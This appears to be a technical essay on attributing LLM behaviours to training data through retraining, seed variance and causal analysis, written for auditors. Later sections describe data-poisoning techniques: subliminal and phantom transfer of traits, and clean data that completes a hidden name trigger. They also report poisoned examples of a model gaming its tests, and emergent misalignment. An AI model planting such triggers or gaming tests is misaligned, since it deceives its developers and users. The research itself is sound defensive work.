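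Influence functions have had mixed results. *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?* (2024) found that they performed poorly in most of the settings it tested. Dai and colleagues had more success with small models of about 67 million parameters, trained on Wikipedia. They studied 15 points of grammar, such as whether "themselves" matches the noun it refers to. For each one, they excluded sentences that contained the construction and used influence functions to choose the 60,000 most helpful of the rest, or 2.5% of the data.

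Retraining without the chosen sentences reduced accuracy by a median of about 12 percentage points more than retraining without matched random ones. Accuracy fell more without the chosen sentences for every point of grammar in all five starting models. Removing sentences chosen for a different point of grammar typically reduced accuracy by only 0.3 points, so the method was not just finding generally useful sentences.

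For the five constructions that were common enough, the researchers also removed 60,000 sentences that contained the construction. This did less damage than removing the influential sentences that lacked it. The comparison is imperfect because other sentences with the construction stayed in the data, but it suggests that an auditor who looks only for training examples that display a behavior could miss more important ones.

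### Scoring attribution methods against real retraining

The standard test of training-data attribution methods, such as influence functions, is the *linear datamodeling score*. In the version described in *Learning to Weight Parameters for Training Data Attribution* (2025), researchers train a model from scratch on each of 100 random halves of the training data. For each half, they add up the attribution scores of its examples to predict how the model will respond to a test input. They then rank the 100 models by predicted response and by actual response. The score is the correlation between the two rankings, and a perfect method would score 1.

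Differences between training runs lower the score even for a good method. *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution* (2026) derives a correction for this. The test also requires a lot of training. *Bergson* (2026), which introduces a software library for attribution, used 400 retrained copies of GPT-2, a small model from 2019.

Jiao, Pan and colleagues (2025) consider retraining without the suspected data impractical for larger models, so they built their benchmark, *DATE-LM*, around practical tasks instead. In one task, they hide fewer than 100 unsafe examples among 10,000 harmless conversations and measure how well each method ranks the unsafe ones first. No method did best on every task, and simple alternatives such as comparing texts by the model's activations were often competitive.

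The unsafe examples became much harder to find when the researchers added refusals of similar requests. For Llama 3.1 8B, the score of LESS, a gradient-based method, fell from 0.63 to 0.37, where 1 is perfect. LESS confused examples that taught the model to refuse with examples that taught it to comply, because they covered the same subjects. The score of Wildguard, a classifier for unsafe text, fell only from 0.83 to 0.82.

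The training examples that researchers label as relevant may not be the ones that affected the model. Jiao and colleagues showed this on an older benchmark, where the task is to find training examples that state a given fact. With Llama 3.1 8B, keyword search placed 87% of them in its top 50 results, while LESS placed only 4% there. The researchers then removed each method's top ten results and retrained the model. It got 39% of the facts right after they removed keyword search's results, and 29% after they removed those from LESS. LESS was therefore better at finding the examples that affected the model, although it did much worse on the retrieval test.

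Rosser and Lee saw a similar mismatch with their risky financial advice. Dropping the 6,000 examples that EK-FAC ranked highest removed 71% of the bad advice, and doing the same with a method based on activations removed 68%. But the retrained model gave misaligned answers 12.2% of the time after the EK-FAC removal and 6.1% after the other.

Researchers can draw the wrong conclusion if they retrain only once. In one of Jiao and colleagues' safety tests, retraining without the 30 examples that an activation-based search had flagged raised the rate of the most harmful responses from 60% to 74%, although that search was very good at finding unsafe examples. The most likely explanation is chance variation between training runs. The researchers averaged over five sets of responses from each model, but that cannot remove this variation.

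### Why developers rarely retrain a frontier model

Pretraining a leading model can occupy a developer's largest computing cluster for weeks or months. Testing a single hypothesis about the pretraining data would take at least three runs: one without the suspected data, one on all the data and one with randomly chosen data removed. The developer would then need to repeat post-training on all three. Using three random seeds for each would bring the total to nine runs, taking computing power the developer could have used to train its next models. Even in Rosser and Lee's small experiments, retraining took more computing power than all the attribution methods they were comparing.

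Developers and researchers therefore take shortcuts that limit what the result can show. Starting from a late checkpoint, as in the OLMo 2 case, saves the most computing power but tests only the data that the model saw after that checkpoint. Stopping early, as in the Tülu 3 case, doesn't show what later training would have done to the behavior. A smaller model takes less computing power to train but may not learn the same things from the same data. Versions of Tülu 3 with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters all learned the same quirks from the same SFT data, but to different degrees.

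Training on a small sample of the data takes even less compute. Rosser and Lee used 1% of Olmo 3's SFT data and trained only a small set of added parameters. Their model gave a usable answer in the role of an assistant 49% of the time, compared with 98% for the released version. Removing suspected data from such a sample can show what causes a behavior in the model trained on it. However, the released model learned from a hundred times as many examples, so it could have picked up the same behavior from data outside the sample.

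## Differences between training runs on the same data

Even a full-size retraining can mislead a developer who does it only once. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) taught open models to reason in Greek. They spent weeks comparing training datasets by their effect on a 1,000-question test, and built five new datasets to improve the score. They then trained one version of the model three times, changing only the random seed, and it scored 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4. That 7.7-point gap was larger than any difference they had attributed to data or method, and it overturned five conclusions they had already written down.

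The same problem affects tests of what causes a behavior. If a model flatters users in 30% of its answers, and one model retrained without the suspected data does so in 22%, the drop could be due to the missing data or to chance.

### Why the same data gives different models

Training runs on the same data can differ in their starting parameters and data order, which depend on the seed. Even runs with the same seed can differ, because processors add many numbers in parallel and the order of the additions can vary. The processors round each intermediate result, so a different order can change the last digits of the total.

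In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) measured how fast tiny differences between training runs grow. They started several runs of a 1-billion-parameter model with the same seed, code and settings. After one training step, the models' parameters differed by about 2.5 parts per million, and after 100 steps by about 2%. By the end of pretraining, models from the same seed were about 94% as far apart as models from different seeds.

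It may not matter much which of the three sources starts the divergence. In *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025), researchers trained sets of five 300-million-parameter models. The standard deviation of the final error within a set was 0.0076 when only the starting parameters varied, 0.0072 when only the data order varied, and 0.0082 when both varied. If the two sources had contributed independently, varying both should have given about 0.0105. Five models are too few for precise estimates, but the figures suggest that one small disturbance can cause most of the variation.

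*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2022; first posted in 2020) calls a training process *underspecified* if it can produce many different models that do equally well on test data resembling the training data. These models can behave differently in real use, though developers often treat them as interchangeable. Unplanned behaviors, such as mentioning goblins, are likely to differ between such models because they may have no effect on test scores.

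Models can also get the same test score while giving different answers. Zhou, Savova and Wang (2025), in *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds*, fine-tuned RoBERTa-large, an older language model, with five different seeds. On one task, judging whether two questions mean the same thing, the models averaged 92.0% accuracy with a standard deviation of 0.07 points. Yet any two models disagreed on about 4% of the question pairs, which is a lot given that each model was wrong on only 8%.

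### The 150-model study

The most direct test of how much this variation affects safety comes from Chang and colleagues, who checked whether two models trained on the same data fail to refuse the same harmful requests. They started with DataDecide, a public collection of models that includes three 1-billion-parameter pretraining runs, each with its own seed, on each of 25 datasets. They post-trained each of these 75 models twice, using SFT followed by DPO, to produce 150 models. The two post-training runs used different seeds, which changed only the order of the examples.

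The researchers gave every model 3,212 prompts designed to get past its refusals and collected 20 responses to each. A classifier labeled each response as a refusal or not, which gave every model a failure rate on every prompt. They then calculated the correlation of these rates between pairs of models, where 1 would mean perfect agreement.

Twenty responses give only a rough estimate of a failure rate, so even two identical models would not correlate perfectly. To correct for this, Chang and colleagues used a formula from 1904:

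*corrected r = r / √(ρ₁ρ₂)*

Here *r* is the measured correlation between two models, and *ρ₁* and *ρ₂* are their reliabilities, meaning how well each model's results agree with those from a second set of its responses. For example, if two models each have a reliability of 0.944, a measured correlation of 0.930 becomes 0.985 after correction. The correction removes the noise from sampling responses, so the remaining gap below 1 reflects real differences between the models.

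| What the two models share | Agreement on which prompts fail | Chance that a prompt that almost always works on one also does on the other |
|---|---|---|
| The same pretraining run | 0.984 | 75.0% |
| Only the pretraining data | 0.811 | 60.9% |
| Neither | 0.779 | 58.7% |

In the last column, "almost always" means at least nine times in ten. Agreement followed the same order for all 25 datasets. Repeating post-training hardly changed the set of prompts that failed, but repeating pretraining on the same data changed the set nearly as much as switching to different data.

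Much of the 0.811 correlation comes from what all the models have in common, since some requests are easier to refuse than others and some wordings work better on every model. On a subset of prompts where the researchers could estimate and subtract these general effects, agreement was 0.946 for models sharing a pretraining run, 0.421 for models sharing only the data, and 0.365 for models sharing neither.

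The classifier often mislabeled refusals as compliance. Its labels gave an average failure rate of 52.8%, which fell to 27.8% when the researchers adjusted it using human labels. Repeating the same mistake on similar responses could make related models seem more alike than they are. However, two of the researchers also labeled 1,200 responses from four of the models by hand, and models that shared a pretraining run still agreed more under those labels.

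The results were different for *how often* a model failed overall. The choice of pretraining data accounted for 49% of the variation between models, the pretraining run for 32%, and the post-training seed for 19%. These estimates are imprecise, with a 95% interval of 12% to 70% for the data's share. Still, an auditor who wants to know why a model fails often should probably look at the data first, although its failure on a particular prompt may result from chance in the pretraining run.

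A single model per dataset gives a poor estimate of even the overall rate. One model's rate typically differed from its dataset's average by 3.4 points, about as much as the datasets' averages differed from each other. Comparing two datasets using one model from each gave the wrong order 23.4% of the time, judged by the averages of all six models trained on each dataset.

Chang and colleagues also pretrained one of the models twice more with its original seed. After post-training, agreement between models from these three runs was 0.844, only slightly above the 0.814 for runs with different seeds on the same dataset and far below the 0.985 for models from the same run. In another test, runs that shared only their starting parameters or only their data order agreed no more than runs that shared neither.

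Reusing a seed recreates a model only if every calculation is exactly repeatable, which is not the case in most long training runs. Without that repeatability, retraining cannot answer Ilyas and Engstrom's question about how data affected one particular model.

### Repeating only the later stages

These results support the common shortcut of retraining from a late checkpoint. Two copies of the same pretrained model that are further trained on the same data will fail on nearly the same prompts, so a large change in which prompts fail is good evidence that a change to the data mattered.

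Chang and colleagues ran such a test by replacing the safety examples in the SFT data with the same number from other public datasets and repeating post-training from the same pretrained models. Agreement between the old and new versions of a model was 0.558, compared with about 0.98 when they changed only the post-training seed. The average failure rate, as measured by the classifier, fell from 49% to 25%.

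This experiment also limits the study's main conclusion. Changing the safety data had a larger effect on which prompts failed than repeating pretraining did, so data does not always matter less than chance. The 25 pretraining datasets were mostly different selections of web text, and every model had learned to refuse from the same examples. Chang and colleagues therefore restrict their comparison to models with the same post-training.

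Failure rates still vary by chance when only the later stages of training are repeated, even if mostly the same prompts fail. In a preliminary check with OLMo 2 1B, changing the post-training seed shifted the refusal rate on one set of prompts by 5.6 points.

Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, found a larger gap. They fine-tuned Llama 3.2 1B and Mistral 7B on two harmless instruction datasets, using five seeds for each combination of model and dataset, and measured the share of 440 unsafe requests that each model fulfilled. In the case with the widest gap between seeds, this share ranged from 0.73 to 0.82, partly because of randomness in the responses. Fine-tuning made the models substantially more harmful in every combination, and one seed would have been enough to notice that effect, but not to measure it accurately.

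Chance matters more when an effect is close to the limit of what a test can detect. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, tested 12 open models for emergent misalignment after fine-tuning them on insecure code with two seeds. Two models became significantly misaligned with both seeds, and three more with only the second. The researchers would have reported the effect in two models if they had used only the first seed, and in five if they had used only the second.

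Some of this inconsistency comes from the cutoff for statistical significance. For Llama 3.1 70B, the insecure code lowered the alignment score by 0.99 points out of 10 with the first seed and by 2.06 with the second, and only the second result counted as significant. The score fell in both runs, so it would be misleading to say that the effect appeared in only one.

### Do larger models vary less?

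The largest models Chang and colleagues tested had 1 billion parameters, far fewer than leading commercial models have. The gap in agreement between models sharing a pretraining run and models sharing only the data did not clearly differ by size within the study. It was 0.204 at 150 million parameters, 0.211 at 300 million and 0.171 at 1 billion.

Other research suggests that larger models may vary less. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) compared the next-word predictions of models that differed only in their seed, at sizes from 14 million to 410 million parameters. Early in training, the models became more alike as they learned which words are common. They then grew apart as they learned to use context, even though their predictions were all improving. Finally, the larger models slowly became more alike again,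 at a rate that increased with size. The smallest models ended up about as different as they had been at the start.

The models came to agree well on frequent words and on grammatical words such as "the", but they disagreed more about rare words at the end of training than before it began. Many unplanned behaviors involve rare words or unusual situations, so larger models could come to agree on ordinary text and still differ in these behaviors.

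Schreiber and Goldstein's results also suggest that larger models may be more consistent across seeds, since the two models that became misaligned with both seeds had 235 billion and 671 billion parameters. But Schreiber and Goldstein varied only the fine-tuning seed, and other models above 200 billion parameters might be less consistent. For example, the pretrained-only version of the largest model was significantly misaligned with just one seed.

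A direct test would require pretraining a large model several times. *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks* (2024) trained ten 7-billion-parameter models that differed only in their starting parameters. According to Chang and colleagues, each took about 15,000 processor-hours, and none had been trained to refuse harmful requests. *Physics of Language Models* (2025) reports that benchmark accuracy still varied greatly across eight seeds at 1.3 billion parameters. For now, nobody outside the leading developers can say how much the behavior of those developers' models would change if they repeated pretraining.

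### Why more prompts cannot replace more runs

A measured failure rate can be wrong for two reasons. One is *sampling noise*, which arises because a model generates text partly at random, so a few hundred responses only estimate how often it misbehaves. The other is *variation between runs* on the same data, which would remain even if the developer could measure every model's rate exactly.

Suppose a developer trains *n* models on the same data and collects *m* responses from each. Let *s* be the standard deviation of the true rate between runs and *v* the variance of a single response. If the responses within each run are independent, the average rate has a variance of

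*s²/n + v/(n·m)*

Sampling more responses reduces only the second term. The table gives the standard error for a behavior that appears in 30% of responses on average, with *s* equal to 5 percentage points.

| Training runs | Responses from each | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 400 | 5.5 points |
| 1 | 10,000 | 5.0 points |
| 4 | 100 | 3.4 points |
| 16 | 100 | 1.7 points |

With one run, 25 times as many responses hardly help. Spreading the original 400 responses over four runs helps much more.

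Adding test questions does not reduce the variation between training runs because, as *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution* points out, every question put to a model depends on the same run. If that run happened to make the model unusually likely to flatter, it will affect answers to a thousand new prompts just as it affected the first hundred. Kirouane and Petrocheilos estimated that the variation between their runs was about twice the error from using only 1,000 questions, so a longer test would have reduced only the smaller source of error.

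*Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation* also compares the variation between training runs with the effect of the data. The researchers retrained models on random subsets of the training data and separated the variance due to the choice of subset from the variance between reruns on the same subset. For a typical test question, the variance between reruns was 0.19 times the variance due to the data in one small language model and 0.39 times in another, but 3.43 times in an image classifier. The result of a single retraining of the image classifier would therefore depend more on chance than on the choice of data.

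The problem is worse for individual training examples. In *A Bayesian Approach To Analysing Training Data Attribution In Deep Learning*, Nguyen, Seo and Oh (2023) found that random variation in training often has a larger effect than a single example does. They recommend trusting an attribution only if the example's influence is consistent across runs, which was rare in their experiments.

### How many runs are enough

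The number of runs needed depends on the size of the effect a developer wants to detect. Suppose the developer trains two groups, or *arms*, of *n* models each, one with the suspected data and one without it. If sampling noise is negligible, the difference between the two averages has a standard error of *s*√(2/*n*).

By convention, a test should have at most a 5% chance of reporting an effect when there is none and at least an 80% chance of detecting a real one, which is its *power*. The first condition requires an observed difference of at least 1.96 standard errors. To meet the second, the true effect *d* must be another 0.84 standard errors larger, or 2.80 in total. Solving *d* = 2.80 · *s*√(2/*n*) for *n* gives

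*n ≈ 15.7 · (s/d)²*

With *s* equal to 5 points, detecting an effect of 10 points takes about 4 runs per arm. Halving the effect quadruples the number of runs, so an effect of 5 points takes about 16. An effect of 2 points takes about 98.

Small experiments need slightly more runs, because the developer must estimate *s* from the same few runs. A standard *t*-test would need about 6 runs per arm instead of 4, and 17 instead of 16. Adding a third arm, with randomly chosen data removed, increases the total number of runs by half.

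Repeating only post-training takes far less computation than repeating pretraining as well. Chang and colleagues' figures imply that the overall failure rate varies by about 2 points when only the post-training seed changes, and by 3.4 when the pretraining run changes too. By the formula, detecting a 5-point effect would take about 3 runs per arm in the first case and 8 in the second. For their 1-billion-parameter models, pretraining took about 745 processor-hours and post-training about 30, so each arm would take about 90 processor-hours with post-training alone and about 6,200 with both.

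The developer also has to know *s* for the specific behavior, because it can differ widely between behaviors of the same models. In Kirouane and Petrocheilos's three runs, the share of answers that ignored the requested format was 10%, 41% and 3%. But all three models almost always reasoned in Greek, and the median length of their reasoning was between 132 and 152 words. One retraining could therefore be informative about the choice of language but nearly useless for the answer format.

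Three runs are enough to show that a behavior varies a lot, but not to measure the variation. Kirouane and Petrocheilos estimated from three runs that their test scores had a standard deviation of 4.4 points, with a 95% interval from 2.3 to 27.7. Their largest single effect was 6.3 points. Detecting it with 80% power would take 8 runs per arm if the true standard deviation were 4.4, but the number ranges from 3 to about 300 across the interval. They preferred 90% power, which by their own estimate required 11 runs per arm, more than they could do.

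The formula also assumes that rates vary smoothly around an average, which is wrong for a behavior that only a few runs produce. Suppose one run in five produces a model that insults users, whether or not the training data includes a suspected dataset. If a developer whose released model insults users retrains three times without that dataset, there is a 51% chance (0.8³) that none of the new models will insult users, even though the dataset is irrelevant. It would take 14 retraining runs to bring that probability below 5%.

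Researchers can sometimes reduce the number of runs by training models in pairs, one with the suspected data and one without it, using the same starting parameters and data order. Random variation that affects both runs equally cancels out. *LoRIF* (2026) used 50 such sets of runs to measure the effects of removing 50 individual examples from the training data of GPT-2 small, which still took 2,550 training runs. Pairing probably helps less in a long pretraining run, since Chang and colleagues found that models with the same seed ended up almost as different from each other as models with different seeds.

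A developer who tests several suspected causes can reuse the runs on unchanged data as the comparison for all of them, so each additional cause requires only its own set of retrained models.

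## Behaviors with several sufficient or joint causes

Testing suspected causes one at a time can give the wrong answer even with enough training runs. Suppose datasets A and B both contain flattery, and either alone would teach a model to flatter users. A developer who retrains without only A or only B still gets a model that flatters users. These results suggest that neither dataset matters, but a model trained without either would not flatter users.

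### How causes combine

Causes can combine in at least four ways that affect a removal test:

- **Joint causes** produce the behavior only together. Removing either one abolishes it.
- In **overdetermination**, two or more causes are present and each would have been enough alone. Removing one changes nothing.
- In **preemption**, one cause produces the behavior and leaves a backup with nothing to do. If fine-tuning makes a model flatter users in every answer, a later reward for flattery can't favor one answer over another. Without the fine-tuning data, the reward would have amplified whatever flattery the model produced by chance.
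- A **diffuse cause** lies thinly across a great many examples. Each contributes too little to detect, and removing a small group of them has almost no effect.

### Repairing the "without it, no effect" test

Lawyers call the simple version of the removal test the "but-for" test. The philosopher David Lewis built a theory of causation on the same idea in 1973. For Lewis, one event depends on another if the first would not have happened without the second, and a cause is anything connected to its effect by a chain of such dependences. The theory fails for datasets A and B, because the flattery depends on neither. It also had trouble with preemption, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* describes Lewis's later revision in response as fairly radical.

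Mackie (1965), in *Causes and Conditions*, had already suggested looking at combinations of conditions. A short circuit can't burn down a house without something flammable nearby. Together they are enough, but so are other combinations, such as arson and gasoline. The short circuit is therefore an *INUS condition*, which Strevens (2007), in *Mackie Remixed*, defines as an insufficient but non-redundant part of an unnecessary but sufficient condition. Dataset A is an INUS condition for flattery because A and the rest of the training, without B, are enough to produce it, and the rest alone is not. Mackie's article also required that no other sufficient combination be present, which would disqualify both datasets, so his account counts them as causes only if that requirement is dropped.

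The usual objection to INUS conditions is that some of them aren't causes. For example, a low barometer reading and a working barometer are together sufficient for low pressure and hence a storm, and the reading is a non-redundant part of that combination, but it doesn't cause the storm.

The legal scholar Richard Wright proposed a similar test in 1985 for cases such as two fires that merge and destroy a house. Under his *NESS test*, a cause is a necessary element of a sufficient set of conditions that actually existed. Each fire meets this test, and so does each dataset. Preemption is harder to handle because the reward for flattery also seems to belong to a sufficient set, although it had no effect. Wright answers that the set must include every step of the causal process, and the step in which the reward favored flattering answers over plain ones never took place. Critics reply that listing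 those steps requires already knowing what causes what.

Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl published a more formal definition in 2005. Roughly, A is a cause if the behavior depends on A when certain other factors are held fixed, with restrictions on which factors can be fixed and at what values. Flattery depends on A if B is held absent. In the preemption case, flattery depends on the fine-tuning data if we hold fixed the fact that the reward taught nothing. Halpern's 2015 revision allows factors to be held only at their actual values, so it treats A and B together as the cause, and each as part of it.

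Andreas and Guenther (2022) argue that the strategy counterfactual theories use to solve these cases gives wrong results for "switches". Suppose a developer must buy data from one of two vendors that sell equally flattering text, and picks the first. If we hold fixed that the second vendor's data was not used, the flattery depends on the choice, so Halpern and Pearl's definition counts the choice as a cause, even though the model would have flattered users either way.

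The definition is useful to an auditor because it suggests a different experiment, removing A from a pipeline that already lacks B.

### Two datasets and four training runs

The table gives invented rates of flattery for every combination of A and B. It ignores random variation between runs.

| Training data | Either is enough | Both are needed | Effects add up | Neither matters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
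| A and B | 30% | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| Only A | 30% | 0% | 15% | 30% |
| Only B | 30% | 0% | 15% | 30% |
| Neither | 0% | 0% | 0% | 30% |
| Shapley value of A, in points | 15 | 15 | 15 | 0 |

The *Shapley value*, in the last row, comes from game theory, where it divides a team's winnings among its members. Some training-data attribution methods use it to divide a behavior among datasets. It averages what A adds over every order in which one could add the datasets. With two datasets there are two orders, so if *v* is the rate of flattery,

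*Shapley value of A = ½ · [v(A) − v(neither)] + ½ · [v(A and B) − v(B)]*

When either dataset is enough to cause the behavior, A adds 30 points if it comes first and nothing if it comes second. When both are needed, A adds nothing if it comes first and 30 points if it comes second. A's average over the two orders is 15 points in both cases, and also when the effects add up. B gets the same average, so each dataset receives half the credit in three situations that need different fixes. Deleting A removes the whole behavior when both datasets are needed, half of it when the effects add up, and none of it when either is enough.

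Removing one dataset at a time separates those three cases. But it can't separate "either is enough" from "neither matters", because the first three rows are identical and only the run with both datasets removed differs. Ten suspected datasets would give 1,024 combinations, so a quicker first step is to remove all ten together. If the behavior survives, the rest of the training is enough to produce it.

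### Why filtering rarely worked on Olmo 3

The most informative study of unplanned behaviors that resist removal is the one by Rosser and Lee, published in July 2026. They fine-tuned the midtrained version of Olmo 3 7B on about 25,000 examples from its SFT data and chose seven habits that became stronger:

- using bold and other structured formatting
- presenting both sides of an issue
- citing ethical frameworks
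- leaning politically liberal
- giving answers friendly to the Chinese government
- telling users that their feelings are valid
- refusing harmful requests and redirecting the user

Several attribution methods then scored every example for its likely contribution to each habit. The methods included influence functions, probes, comparisons of activations, and an LLM judge that only read the examples. The researchers removed the highest-scoring 10% or 25% of examples, retrained, and compared the result with that of removing the same number at random.

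The methods had worked on a planted behavior. In the mixture of risky financial advice and harmless conversations, the judge found 97% of the bad advice, and removing what it flagged cut misaligned answers from 18.7% to 0%. Removing the probe's choices cut them to 2.7%. But on most of the Olmo habits, no method did better than random removal. Only about 50 of the examples (0.2%) combined "valid" with words such as "feelings" or "concern". Removing the 2,500 examples that a method ranked highest did not make the model say "your feelings are valid" any less often.

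The planted test was easier in one respect, because the researchers removed half of the mixture, enough to take out all the bad advice, whereas they removed at most a quarter of the Olmo data. If more than a quarter of the examples encouraged a habit, even a perfect ranking would have left some behind. For the habit of presenting both sides, they tried using the judge's ranking to remove progressively more data. The habit weakened, but no faster than when they removed examples at random.

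A different experiment helps explain these failures. Rosser and Lee trained the midtrained model only on coding problems, and separately only on reasoning and science problems. Most of the habits appeared each time, including the liberal lean and the presentation of both sides, which means these habits are overdetermined. If either group of problems alone is enough to produce a habit, removing just one group will leave the habit in place, and so will removing a few thousand examples chosen from both.

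Refusal was the exception. It did not increase after training on coding or reasoning problems alone. It fell when the researchers removed the examples that the probe or the judge ranked highest for refusal, and it returned when they added the top-ranked quarter of the examples to the coding data. Together, the removal and addition tests are strong evidence that these examples caused refusal.

### Two explanations for the habits that remained

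Rosser and Lee offer two explanations. Fine-tuning may teach the habits through faint signals spread over all the data, which would make the cause diffuse. Or the midtrained model may already have the habits as part of one or more assistant "personas", and fine-tuning on almost any assistant data may bring them out. In that case, midtraining and fine-tuning are joint causes, but any large enough portion of the fine-tuning data can bring out the habits.

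They favor the second explanation for most of the habits and have some evidence for it. Olmo 3's midtraining included instructions and worked reasoning, so the model had seen assistant-like text before SFT. When they started the midtrained model's reasoning with "Okay," it behaved more like the fine-tuned model on almost every measure, and for some habits the difference disappeared. A clear gap remained for bold formatting, validating feelings and refusal, the same three habits that had been weaker after training on coding alone. This suggests that fine-tuning did teach them to some extent.

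The researchers also repeated parts of the study on the model from before midtraining. After four times as much fine-tuning, it showed mostly the same habits. Filtering worked somewhat better than on the midtrained model, especially for validating feelings, and the difference between coding-only training and full training was larger. Midtraining therefore seems to explain some of the resistance to filtering, but it can't explain all of it, because the habits also appeared without midtraining.

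Attribution methods usually estimate the effect of removing a few examples. Google DeepMind's *Why Do Naive SFT Filters for Safety Properties Fail* explains that this effect will be close to zero if any large enough subset of the data can produce the behavior. Gemini's date confusion and blackmail fit this description, since swapping the teacher's responses to certain prompts removed both behaviors but dropping those prompts did not.

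Rosser and Lee's small adapter and 1% data sample also limit their results, since a model with so little fine-tuning may rely more than the released one on what it learned earlier. One reader disputes their finding that stripping bold from the training data did not reduce bolding. After a quick replication, the reader reported that stripping bold from the right data did reduce it, and thought the researchers had altered only the coding data. In the replication, the midtrained model already used bold in 69% of answers, compared with 29% in the original study, possibly because the questions were different. The reader warned that the replication might contain errors, so it is still unclear whether bolding resists changes to the data.

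### Traits carried by data that looks unrelated

Diffuse signals like those in Rosser and Lee's first explanation do exist. In 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues described *subliminal learning*, in which a model picks up a trait from text that seems unrelated to the trait. For example, they told a teacher model to love cats and had it continue lists of numbers. A student model fine-tuned on only those numbers sometimes showed a preference for cats too.

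The effect is real, but it depends on how the student is trained and on the system prompt. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* that it was strongest with an adapter of intermediate size and disappeared when they trained all of the model's parameters. One student named the wolf as its favorite animal 50.4% of the time under the system prompt used in its training, but only 12.9% without a system prompt, close to the original model's 8.9%. An auditor who tested that student without the prompt would probably have missed the preference.

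In *Can Data Attribution Filter Out Subliminal Learning?*, Weckbecker, Jena and colleagues (2026) ranked number lists by their estimated contribution to such a preference and trained a separate student on each tenth of the ranking. A good ranking should produce a strong preference from the top tenth and almost none from the bottom. For Olmo 3 7B, the preferences from the top and bottom tenths were indistinguishable with every method, except when the animal was a dog. For Qwen2.5 3B and dogs, by contrast, training on the top 30% of the lists had as much effect as training on all of them.

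The results improved when the researchers ranked individual tokens and stopped the model from learning from some of them. Influence functions then had at least some success with every model and animal. A likely reason is that the signal sits in a small share of the tokens, scattered over many lists, so averaging over a whole list hides it. A cause can therefore be spread over many examples but limited to a few tokens in each, which an auditor who removes whole examples would miss. Filtering tokens is not a general solution, though. When Bergen, Bhalla and colleagues planted behaviors in Llama 3.1 8B for *Anatomy of Post-Training*, it was less reliable for broad traits than for narrow ones.

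Subliminal learning usually requires a teacher and student that started from the same model, but phantom transfer does not. *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) showed that a model's fondness for a country, person or religion can pass to unrelated models through short, ordinary-looking answers, even after a filter has removed everything that seems connected with it. In one case, GPT-4.1 named Catholicism as its favorite 64% of the time when the researchers had removed a random tenth of the data, and 66% of the time when they had instead used a filter given an exact description of what to look for.

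That filter removed less than 6% of the data, and every remaining answer came from the biased teacher. Answers from the same teacher without the bias had almost no such effect. The experiment so establishes the source of the trait beyond reasonable doubt, but Draganov and colleagues have not identified which features of the text carry it.

### Clean data that completes the effect of poisoned data

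Joint causes can be just as hard to spot, because one of them may look harmless. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) instructed Qwen3 8B to answer in German, then had it continue 5,000 lists of numbers for a user called Michael. None of the data contained any German, and a student model trained on these lists never answered in German. The researchers then added 100,000 lists that the same model had written without the instruction, for users with other names or none. A new student trained on both sets answered Michael in German 72% of the time and everyone else in English.

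Longer training does not explain the change, since the poisoned lists alone had no effect after the same number of steps. The effect also appeared without a biased teacher. Training on 19th-century bird names that have fallen out of use made Qwen adopt a 19th-century persona in 8.1% of its answers to Michael. Adding bird names that are still in use raised this to 71.9%, though the researchers found that the model judging the answers was lenient.

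Clarke and colleagues explain this with a simple regression model. In the poisoned data, the name and the task always occur together, so the student can't tell which of them goes with German. It links German to the task, which is a much larger part of the prompt than a name, and ordinary questions don't involve that task. The clean lists show the same task without German, which leaves the name as the better predictor. The model predicts that the student will show a fraction *L* of the trait when the name appears:

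*L = 1 / (1 + c/nₚ + c/(a + q·n꜀))*

Here *nₚ* and *n꜀* are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and *q* measures how similar their tasks are, from 0 to 1. The constants *a* and *c* represent the student's resistance to linking the trait with the task and with the name. With the researchers' values of 50 and 1,500, the 5,000 poisoned lists give *L* = 3% alone and 76% with 100,000 closely matched clean lists. These figures are close to the measured 0% and 72%, but the researchers chose the constants for illustration, so the match does not test the model. Two other experiments give it better support. The effect disappeared when the researchers removed the names, and also when they replaced all the clean lists with unrelated instructions.

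The regression model doesn't cover every case. When trained on 50,000 or more poisoned lists, Google's Gemma 3 4B learned to answer Michael in German without any clean data. The same kind of data can therefore be one of two joint causes in small amounts and a sufficient cause by itself in large amounts.

The effect on harmful behavior was smaller. The poisoned examples showed a model gaming its tests under a system prompt that asked it to do so. After training on those examples alone, Qwen gave misaligned answers 6.7% of the time under that prompt. After training on an equally large dataset that was 20% poisoned and 80% clean, it did so 15.7% of the time. These experiments used small models and data that the researchers had designed, so they do not show how often the effect occurs by accident, but they do show that checking each dataset separately can miss a problem. In the German case, an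 auditor who tested the poisoned lists alone would have called them harmless, while one who removed the clean lists from the mixture would have found that the clean lists were a cause.

### When removing the suspected data changes nothing

A null result from the removal protocol supports only the conclusion that the removed examples are not necessary for the behavior, given the rest of the data and the training procedure. A developer can infer that deleting those examples will not solve the problem.

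Even that requires enough training runs, because chance variation between them can hide a real effect.

A precise null result still doesn't show that the examples had no part in the original model's behavior, because they may have been one of several sufficient causes, or the one that preempted a backup. Nor does it show that the method that chose them was wrong. Further experiments can distinguish some of these possibilities:

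| Experiment | What it can reveal |
|---|---|
| Remove all the suspected groups together | Whether they were backups for one another |
| Add the suspected examples to data that does not produce the behavior | Whether they are enough in that setting |
| Keep the prompts but use another model's responses | Whether the responses carry a diffuse cause |
| Test the checkpoint from before the stage in question | Whether the model already had the behavior |

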